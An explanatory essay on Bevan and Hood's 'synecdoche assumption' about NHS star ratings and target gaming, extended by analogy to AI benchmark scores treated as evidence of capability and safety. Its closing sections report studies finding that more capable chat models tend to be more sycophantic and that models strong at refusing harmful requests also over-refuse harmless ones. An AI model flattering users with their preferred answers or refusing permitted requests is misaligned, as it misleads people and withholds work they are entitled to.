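# Bevan and Hood's synecdoche assumption and the use of benchmarks as evidence of AI safety

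## The 2006 argument: a measured part taken for the whole

The synecdoche assumption is that performance on the measured part of an activity adequately represents performance on the whole. Synecdoche is the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as when "hands" means workers. The idea comes from *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a paper about English hospitals by Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist at the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford.

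People who test AI systems take a similar step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An evaluation is any organised test of an AI system's abilities or behaviour, including benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) says that current language conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. Bevan and Hood did not write about AI, but *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) applied their account of gaming to it. Applying the synecdoche assumption to benchmark scores is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on the details of the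 original argument.

### The star ratings

In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing yearly ratings of zero to three stars for trusts, the organisations that make up the English National Health Service (NHS), such as hospital groups and ambulance services. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score. A small set of "key targets" counted more than a wider "balanced scorecard" of indicators. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations.

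The best-known key targets concerned speed. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Accident and emergency departments had to see 90 per cent of patients within four hours from March 2003, and 98 per cent from January 2005. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a shorter article for the *British Medical Journal*, a trust that failed on key targets risked a rating of zero and its chief executive risked the sack, while a trust with three stars could enjoy "earned autonomy", which meant less detailed inspection. The government published the ratings, so managers also faced "naming and shaming". The fifth and last set of ratings came out in July 2005.

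Bevan helped develop the ratings, and until September 2003 he directed the office for information on healthcare performance at the Commission for Health Improvement, the health service inspectorate.

Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning, though English managers who failed risked only their jobs. They saw a case for targets, because nobody can watch everything in a large organisation and some indirect control is unavoidable. A target regime works rather like a thermostat. The centre sets measurable goals in advance, monitors performance against them, and attaches consequences to the results. Many managers liked this, since the older alternative was a "double bind" in which they had to pursue conflicting and half-stated objectives and failed whatever they did. The problem is that the centre has to assume that the part of performance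 it measures adequately represents the whole.

### Dials, tin openers and the part with no data

Bevan and Hood write $\alpha$ for the part of performance that the government treats as a priority, $\beta$ for everything else, and $M[\cdot]$ for the indicators that measure a domain. They split $\alpha$ by the quality of the available measures, using two metaphors from a 1995 book on performance indicators by Carter, Klein and Day. A dial is a measure good enough to read directly, and a tin opener is an imperfect one that can only prompt someone to investigate.

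| Domain | Available measure | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_g$, priority with good measures | Dials, $M[\alpha_g]$ | Waiting times |
| $\alpha_i$, priority with imperfect measures | Tin openers, $M[\alpha_i]$ | Mortality and readmission rates |
| $\alpha_n$, priority with no usable data | None | Clinical quality of much of the care |
| $\beta$, outside the priorities | No target | Follow-up appointments after a first outpatient visit |

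Surgical death rates can prompt an investigation (a "tin opener") but cannot measure performance directly (a "dial"). Bevan and Hood put the typical rate at about 2 per cent. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and a single extra death raises the year's rate by half. A high rate may reflect poor surgery, unusually sick patients or chance, and a low rate may hide poor surgery, so someone has to investigate before judging the surgeon.

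Government by targets then rests on two assumptions about measurement:

- *Omission*: leaving out $\beta$ and $\alpha_n$ does not matter.
- *Adequacy*: either the dials alone, $M[\alpha_g]$, are a reliable basis for the regime, or the dials and tin openers together, $M[\alpha_g] + M[\alpha_i]$, are an adequate one.

A further part of the assumption is that the distribution of performance does not matter. An ambulance trust that reaches exactly 75 per cent of emergencies in time has met its target whether the callers it reaches late are scattered across the county or all live in the same few villages.

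Bevan and Hood say that these assumptions "would not be trivial even in a world where no gaming took place". The synecdoche argument does not depend on cheating, although most of the paper's colourful material concerns it. Omitting part of performance is harmless only if that part is unimportant, which is hard to believe of clinical quality in a hospital, or if it rises and falls with the measured part, so that hospitals with short waits also tend to have good surgeons. The second condition is possible, but it is an empirical claim, and the centre cannot check it for $\alpha_n$, so named because no usable data exist for it. The adequacy assumption also poses a dilemma. A regime that relies only on dials will be narrow, because good measures are few, while one that adds tin openers will be broader but will reward and punish some trusts by mistake.

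The Bristol Royal Infirmary best illustrates how the part can fail to represent the whole even when nobody has falsified a figure or neglected a patient for the sake of a target. In the 1990s its children's heart surgery unit had very high mortality. The staff did not try to conceal the evidence, and the public inquiry opened by saying that this was not a story of bad people. Star ratings did not yet exist, but Bevan and Hood point out that such deaths would not have damaged Bristol's rating even if there had been one, because the deaths fell in $\beta$, or at best in $\alpha_n$.

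The single summary score makes the problem worse because it appears to rate the whole hospital. Someone who sees 50 separate indicators can at least notice what is missing from the list. A clinical service could be scandalously poor in a three-star trust or excellent in a trust with no stars.

### When people respond to the measure

Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion", which means meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose, or letting performance fall where no target applies. They take three forms of gaming from the history of Soviet planning, and Thomas and Uminsky later repeated these for readers in AI.

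The ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job then has a reason to do less than they could. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would fulfil the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. Goddard and colleagues found ratchet effects in England's health care cost targets during the 1990s.

The threshold effect is the crowding of performance around a target, because units below it have to improve while units above it lose nothing by slipping back towards it. English ambulance trusts aimed to meet the 75 per cent target and not to exceed it. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where a crew can reach more callers in eight minutes. People in the villages would then wait longer, and the trust as a whole could not get far past 75 per cent.

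A planner cannot easily avoid both effects at once. Basing each unit's target on its own past performance discourages units from settling at a common level, but it strengthens the ratchet effect. Setting one target for the whole system removes the ratchet effect, but units then cluster around that target again.

Output distortion means meeting a target by letting important but unmeasured performance get worse. Soviet factories met their quotas but neglected quality, a complaint made from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's. Managers at a Bristol eye clinic met the waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

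How much of this a regime suffers depends on motive as well as opportunity. Bevan and Hood stretch an older distinction between "knights" and "knaves", which they owe to the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand, into four types:

- Saints may not share all the centre's goals, but their sense of public service is so strong that they disclose their own failings. St George's Healthcare NHS Trust in London twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme in 2000, and suspended the work itself.
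- Honest triers broadly share the goals. They do not advertise their failures and do not fiddle the figures. The Bristol heart unit belongs here.
- Reactive gamers also broadly share the goals, but will game the system given a reason and an opportunity. When the government required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.
- Rational maniacs do not share the goals, and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and who seems to have been able to stop when he thought himself under suspicion.

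Only reactive gamers and rational maniacs game. A target regime therefore needs some assurance about who is out there and how they will behave, and Bevan and Hood state it as three conditions:

- (i) saints and honest triers make up a substantial part of the providers, with reactive gamers and rational maniacs in the minority;
- (ii) the introduction of targets does not shift many providers from the honest types to the gaming types;
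- (iii) the dials, $M[\alpha_g]$, cover so large a share of $\alpha$ that gaming stays insignificant even if (i) and (ii) fail.

The regime needs either both (i) and (ii) or (iii) alone. Under the first option, the workforce must be honest and must stay honest after targets are introduced.

Bevan and Hood borrow Gresham's law, the maxim that bad money drives out good, to explain how gaming can spread to honest managers. Two trusts might both see 88 per cent of emergency patients within four hours when the target is 90. One reports 88 and loses stars in the published ratings, and perhaps its chief executive. The other keeps patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock starts later, and reports 91. Everyone in the service can see which trust was rewarded. After a year or two, some managers at the honest trust become reactive gamers, though they want the same things for their patients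 as before. Le Grand had made much the same point, that a regime that rewards whoever produces the right numbers can turn knights into knaves. The economist Joseph Berliner found "heroic periods" in Soviet history when large numbers of managers gave planners truthful information, but he thought them exceptional.

Condition (iii) relies on good measures rather than good people, but it covers only $\alpha$. Even if a trust had a good measure for every priority, it could still divert resources from $\beta$ to improve its measured results, which is gaming by Bevan and Hood's own definition. Condition (iii) therefore protects the regime only if omitting $\beta$ does not matter, which is the synecdoche assumption again.

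### Goodhart's law and the builder's bonus

Two older ideas partly overlap with Bevan and Hood's argument. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave this idea its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

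Bevan and Hood cite Goodhart's law as a law about gaming, which is a little too narrow. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, one of which, called regressional, involves no gaming. Suppose a measure equals the true goal plus random noise, $M = G + \varepsilon$. Selecting the highest scorers then favors units with lucky noise as well as those with high true values. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a unit that scores $m$ has an expected true value of only $m/2$.

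Even so, every version of Goodhart's law requires a relationship between the measure and the goal, and some pressure, from selection or control, that weakens it. The synecdoche assumption can fail where no such relationship ever existed. Let the whole be $W = P + Q$, where $P$ is the measured part and $Q$ is the unmeasured part. If $P$ and $Q$ are independent, even a noiseless measurement of $P$ with no stakes attached does not change the uncertainty about $Q$.

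Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, come closer, because they study an agent with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. In one of their cases, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to her. The builder is content to work up to a certain total effort, dislikes work beyond it, and does not mind how he divides his time. If she pays any bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on detail costs him money, so he spends none and the job is worthless. If she pays a fixed wage, he works up to his limit and divides the time as she asks. The fixed wage is better, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure.

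The model also supports using targets in some cases. If work on either of two tasks makes the other easier, there is a stronger case for rewarding the one that can be measured. Whether the tasks in a given hospital compete or support each other is an empirical question.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive, which solves their problem of how the agent divides his effort but doesn't establish what the score is evidence of. With a fixed wage, the builder no longer has a reason to skimp on detail, but the homeowner who knows only that he finished on time still does not know whether the joints are sound. The synecdoche assumption concerns what she infers from his finishing on time, and she makes that inference whether or not she pays a bonus.

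### Four outcomes behind one report

The centre does not know how many of its trusts are saints, triers, gamers or maniacs. When a trust reports that it has met its targets, Bevan and Hood conclude, the centre cannot tell which of these has happened:

1. All is well, and performance is what the centre would wish in every domain, measured or not.
2. Performance is as desired where the centre measures it, but at the expense of unacceptably poor performance in $\alpha_n$ or $\beta$.
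3. The figures look fine, but the trust's actions are at odds with the purpose of the targets. It has hit the target and missed the point.
4. The trust missed its targets and concealed the failure, by exploiting loose definitions or by making up data.

An audit of the figures could in principle expose the fabrication in the fourth case. It would help less with the second and third, where every number may be accurate. None of the four cases describes the Bristol heart unit, where nobody had sacrificed the children's operations to improve a waiting time or hidden a missed target. The unmeasured part was bad while the measured part might have been perfectly good, and the trust's report to the centre would have read the same as in the four cases.

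## What the English evidence showed, 2001 to 2026

Under the star ratings, English trusts reported very good results. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Bevan and Hood, who took these figures from the National Audit Office, add that more people were using the departments by then, and that shorter stays seemed to have made patients more satisfied. In 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and three years later the slowest trust reached nearly 70 per cent. By the end of March 2003, on the official count, almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern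 Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

The trusts reported many of these numbers themselves, and could lose stars if the numbers were poor. It is therefore unclear whether the improvements were real, whether care that nobody measured got worse as a result, and whether a trust's stars indicated the quality of its other work.

### Checking the dials

In 2004/05, official figures showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said that they had. The two sources differed even though a waiting time seems a good example of a dial, since measuring it takes only two readings of a clock. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap does not prove that anyone falsified anything. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent in 2002/03, which suggests that some of the progress was real, but this 8-point gain was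 smaller than the 19-point gain in the official figures since 2002.

Some hospitals improved their figures only while the government was measuring them. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period. The figures could be accurate for that period but misleading about the rest of the year. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, and inspectors found that hospitals had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

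The ambulance figures had a different problem, which *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes. Richard Hamblin had analysed the response times after inspectors raised concerns. When staff record arrivals honestly, a chart of the number of calls at each response time slopes down unevenly, with no jump at eight minutes. In some trusts the chart had a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop, which implies staff had recorded response times of between eight and nine minutes as eight or less. To test this, the inspectorate fitted a regression to the calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number in the following minute. In most of the cases it judged significant, the actual number lay outside the 95 per cent prediction interval.

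About a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times in this way. Another trust had a spike at every minute, but because of poor record-keeping, as staff entered many times by hand to the nearest minute. Trusts also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed as such ranged from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent.

Hospital waiting lists had errors as well. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

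Even the best measures were less reliable than they looked, which bears on the adequacy assumption. Across the studies they cite, Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7 and 33 per cent. That would make gamers a minority, as the regime requires, though Bevan and Hood call this "not proven" because nobody had looked systematically. They also think that the ratings were turning honest trusts into gamers. The evidence for that is thinner, because each check counted gamers only once and so could not show a rise.

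### What the stars left out

At least 25 patients lost their sight at the Bristol eye clinic, and the harm became known because staff had filled in clinical incident forms for their patients. The case shows that leaving follow-up care out of the targets mattered, but one clinic cannot show how often such harm occurred.

Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult critical care. This is a direct test of the synecdoche assumption because it shows whether a hospital's stars indicated how well it treated its sickest patients. The study covers only one service, though a major one, and the stars may have been a better guide to others.

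### Ambulances in four countries

All four countries of the UK set the same ambulance target, but only England tied it to a published rating that could embarrass a trust and get its chief executive dismissed. Bevan and Hamblin treated this as a natural experiment. In England, 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The Welsh service missed the 75 per cent target and then the easier targets of 65 and 60 per cent that replaced it. From 2004, Scotland reached less than 60 per cent of the calls the target covered in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06, although both had later deadlines than England.

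Altered records do not explain the difference. The inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic "corrections" improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent, while performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. A trust could therefore have falsified some times and still have been responding faster than before. But the estimate covers only the altered times. Bevan and Hamblin worry more about which calls trusts classed as life-threatening and when they started the clock, and they have no similar estimate for either.

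The improvement also did not extend to less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target. Only one trust reached 75 per cent of these calls within eight minutes in 2000–01, and only one did in 2004–05. Between those years, the lowest figure for any trust fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Anyone who inferred from the headline number that ambulances in general were getting faster would have been wrong.

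It is also unclear how many lives the faster responses saved. The health service justified the target by saying that it could prevent up to 1,800 deaths a year from heart attacks among people under 75. Survival is linked to speed. In Scotland in the 1990s, 6 per cent of cardiac arrest patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if they had arrived within five. But these data predate the English ratings, and Bevan and Hamblin cite Goodhart's law as a reason the relationship might not hold afterwards. They suggest also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved but that number did not, someone should ask how the trust had improved its times.

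The gaming continued after it was exposed. In 2006 the Department of Health reported that six of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Control room staff at the Wiltshire trust changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had found the trust to be one of the worst offenders.

### Planned operations in England and Scotland

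The economists Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked at waits for planned treatment, for which England set a maximum that fell from 18 months to six between 2001 and 2005. Scotland had no comparable regime in the years they studied. They compared the change in England with the change in Scotland:

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

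where $E$ and $S$ are waits in the two countries. On this measure the targets made waits 13 days shorter on average. At the 90th percentile, which only the longest-waiting tenth of patients exceed, they were 55 days shorter.

These numbers depend heavily on the comparison with Scotland. The published coefficients imply that the average wait fell by about 4.4 days in England and rose by about 8.2 in Scotland, so most of the 13-day difference is a rise that England is assumed to have avoided. If English waits would have risen less than Scottish waits without the targets, the targets had a smaller effect. Average waits had moved in much the same way in both countries before the policy, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later followed the Scottish pattern, which supports the comparison.

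Propper and colleagues then looked for harm elsewhere, which tested the omission assumption. They found no detectable change in emergency admissions or in how long patients with planned admissions stayed in hospital. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average rate of 1.7 per cent.

They did find that hospitals manipulated their lists. A hospital could stop a patient's wait from counting by "suspending" the patient as not ready for treatment or by removing the patient from the list. English hospitals did more of both when more of their patients were about to breach the target. The estimates imply that a hospital at the 90th percentile of this pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th. It also suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more, so the pressure increased treatment more than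 manipulation.

Propper and colleagues conclude that the suspensions and removals were either sensible list management or too few to affect overall outcomes. They also call their quality measures "quite crude". The measures cover patients treated in hospital, so they would miss anyone who was removed from the list and never treated. Death rates would also reveal little about someone who spent another year in pain waiting for a new hip. No study of this kind can fully test the omission assumption, because part of it concerns care for which there are no usable data.

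Other evidence is mixed. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) reports signs that hospitals under pressure to cut waits discharged some patients too early, and that more of them returned to hospital within 28 days. But it reports that shorter waits are associated with larger improvements in health, as judged by patients.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour emergency target at all 155 hospital trusts in England. They looked for "effort substitution", meaning less effort on unmeasured work, and for gaming, which they define as making measured performance look better than it is, a narrower definition than Bevan and Hood's. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of either problem. This counts against the idea that the cancelled operations and similar stories reflected a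 national pattern, but it does not show that the stories were false. A later study of individual patients' records did find distortion.

### Fewer deaths, and some pointless admissions

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used records of 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The star ratings had ended by then, but hospitals were still fined for missing the four-hour target. The target applied to every hospital in England and there were no systematic records from before it began, so they could not compare regions with and without the target, or results before and after it.

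Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the bunching of patients at the four-hour mark. More than 10 per cent of patients left the department in the ten minutes before that mark. The researchers assumed that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours or after 400 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to those patients and extended it across the gap to estimate when the other patients would have left without a target. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer.

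Hurrying these patients also changes the mix of people who leave before four hours, since patients with long stays tend to be sicker. Gruber and colleagues therefore worked out how the change in mix alone would affect admissions and deaths, and attributed the rest to the target. Admissions rose by about 12 per cent. The extra patients did not have detectably more procedures or longer stays in hospital, so many of the admissions seem to have been "placeholders" to stop the four-hour clock. Costs over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent.

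Among patients whom the target affected, deaths within 30 days of the visit nevertheless fell by 14 per cent, or about 0.4 percentage points. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary of the same research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), says that deaths within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent. That is a reduction of only about 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients have died by then. The absolute reduction is only slightly smaller than at 30 days. The IFS estimates that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in total in 2012–13.

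The result depends on the assumption that doctors did not pick particular kinds of patient to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing patients on characteristics that a hospital cannot change. The hurried patients matched the others in age and in how many had come by ambulance, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. The estimate takes each hospital's staff and equipment as given, so it does not measure the effect of introducing the target.

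The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. The target cut waits most for patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, and deaths also fell most among them, although their admissions rose no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. The benefits were largest for conditions where speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and there was no apparent benefit for several cancers.

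Gaming and real benefit can come from the same deadline. When a patient has been in the department for three hours and fifty minutes, the doctor may admit them for a minor complaint with no medical purpose, which Bevan and Hood would call hitting the target and missing the point. The same deadline may bring specialist treatment forward by an hour for a patient with sepsis. Both patients add to the spike at four hours. A spike in the ambulance data was a sign of false entries, but Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the hospitals' recorded times and concluded that probably fewer than 1 per cent were miscoded, so most of this spike came from real decisions that doctors made in a hurry.

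The finding is strong evidence that a target can be worthwhile despite gaming, but it gives much less support to the synecdoche assumption. Gruber and colleagues show that pressure to shorten waits improved survival, but not that a hospital with short waits also has good surgeons or a safe maternity ward. Propper and colleagues likewise estimate how the targets affected care, not how well a hospital's score indicates the quality of the rest of its care. The four-hour target may have been good policy even if the resulting figure was poor evidence about the hospital as a whole.

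### The league tables return

Public ranking returned in September 2025, when the health secretary, Wes Streeting, launched quarterly league tables. According to the trade journal HSJ (2026), they rank 205 trusts on about 30 indicators, covering waiting times, access to cancer care, urgent care and finances. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* describes three overall tables, one for each type of trust. A trust appears in only one, even if it provides several kinds of service. Managers can again be penalised for poor results. According to a summary of the launch by the British Orthopaedic Association (2025), senior managers of persistently failing trusts could have their pay docked.

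NHS Providers, the membership body for trusts, points out that any trust in deficit is confined to the bottom half of its table, however well it treats its patients. This rule makes the rankings especially hard to read as a guide to care, because a patient cannot tell from a low rank whether the hospital provides poor care or is short of money.

Thea Stein, chief executive of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, objected on the day of the launch. In *New league tables of limited use to patients* (Nuffield Trust, 2025), she said that the calculations could not include many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival, and that trusts might concentrate on whatever would raise their rank. In a July 2026 blog post, reported by HSJ, she wrote that after nine months the tables were "actively obscuring" the quality of local services and had created "exactly the conditions in which gaming behaviour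 tends to emerge". She proposed keeping the framework as an internal management tool and scrapping the public tables.

Her first complaint is the synecdoche problem, though she doesn't call it that, and it holds even if every trust is honest. Her second is a prediction, since she describes conditions for gaming rather than cases of it, but the history of the star ratings makes it reasonable.

Her remedy is harder to assess, because such systems may depend on publicity to work. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a report ranking 24 hospitals, sent a private report to a second group and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the published report made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in either of the other groups. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if a system gives nobody a reason to game it, people will probably not take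 it seriously. Keeping the rankings private might therefore reduce both gaming and improvement. NHS England still publishes the tables and released a new edition on 10 September 2026.

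## AI benchmark scores read as capability and as safety, 2020 to 2026

Thomas and Uminsky, who brought Bevan and Hood's account of gaming into AI research, argue that AI worsens the usual problems with metrics because training a model means optimising a metric. They also say that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, which is closer to the synecdoche assumption, but their examples are not Bevan and Hood's. In one, researchers searched medical records for the best predictors of a stroke, which turned out to include accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed only who had received a diagnosis, so the model was largely predicting who uses health care a lot.

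Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected to treating a few popular benchmarks as measures of general ability. The title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to this museum. Researchers treated high scores on them as progress towards general vision or language understanding, although the tasks seemed to have been chosen because they were easy to collect. Raji and colleagues accepted that such benchmarks are useful but denied that any finite dataset can represent a general ability. They called this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test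 measures what its makers or users say it measures.

This is close to Bevan and Hood's omission assumption, where the unmeasured part is everything beyond the museum door. But their account of gaming seems to have spread without their synecdoche argument, and it is hard to find later work on AI that takes the argument from them. Researchers have still tested much the same assumption under other names.

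### Capability scores that rise together

For AI capability, what a benchmark leaves out often does rise and fall with what it includes, which makes the omission fairly harmless. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to put models on a single scale. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

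$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(s_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $s_b$ sets how steeply scores climb, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If $s_b = 1$, a model one unit more capable scores 73 per cent.

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so about four-fifths were missing, and a single index number for each model had to stand in for the missing scores. The index did fairly well when compared with an outside measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that length. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75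 per cent alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent.

Models can also keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores fall. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, one of the benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticise. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, so someone who had used the old test to choose the better of two models would usually have chosen correctly.

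This is a good reply to the claim that a finite test can reveal nothing about general ability, but it has limits. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The index also separates generations of models better than it separates close competitors. Almost any test will put GPT-5 above Claude 2, but the top ten models in the ranking lay within about 0.2 units of each other, at a time when the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year.

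Benchmarks' rankings of models are more trustworthy than the benchmarks' names. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other. A high reasoning score is therefore decent evidence that a model is capable, but weak evidence of any ability specific to reasoning.

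Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass and using it as a certificate. A developer who wants to know whether a model is improving needs only the right direction, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs the level of the score to be meaningful. The ImageNet experiment supports the first use and undermines the second. It also tested models on new pictures for the same task, so it cannot show that rankings hold when the task changes or when some developers have trained harder for the test than others. Correlations among existing benchmarks cannot show how models perform on tasks that have no benchmark.

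### Safety scores that track capability

For the same reply to work for safety, safety scores would have to rise and fall together, and for some reason other than general capability. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the second part of this in three steps:

1. They made a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
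2. They found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variance. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled scores multiplied by these weights.
3. They arranged each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares two rankings, and runs from 100 per cent if they are identical to −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

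ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2 per cent with capability. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, so ETHICS looked like another capability benchmark. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8 per cent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. A test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, on which knowing less counts as safer, had a correlation of −87.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

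Sometimes the choice of formula is enough to cause this. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better and which splits into two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, and another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. The second term gives them 0.09 and 0.24, and the more accurate model wins a contest that was supposed to be about calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 per cent correlation between accuracy and the Brier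 measure, against 20.1 per cent for a measure based on the first term alone.

A safety benefit can be real even if it correlates with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, though Ren and colleagues would prefer safety researchers to work on problems that growth in capability will not fix. One part of safety is a poor stand-in for the whole because this growth improves some parts and worsens others. The growth that raises a model's score on ETHICS also increases its knowledge of biological weapons.

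The models in that study are now old, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer ones, and their results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

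### Safety scores that disagree

Safety benchmarks that do not simply track capability often fail to track each other. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, and found that the correlations were often close to zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and so did badly on tests of over-refusal.

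Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are poor. Safety may have many parts that are not necessarily correlated, so each benchmark could be a fair measure of its own part. But a good result on one part would then give little reason to expect a good result on another.

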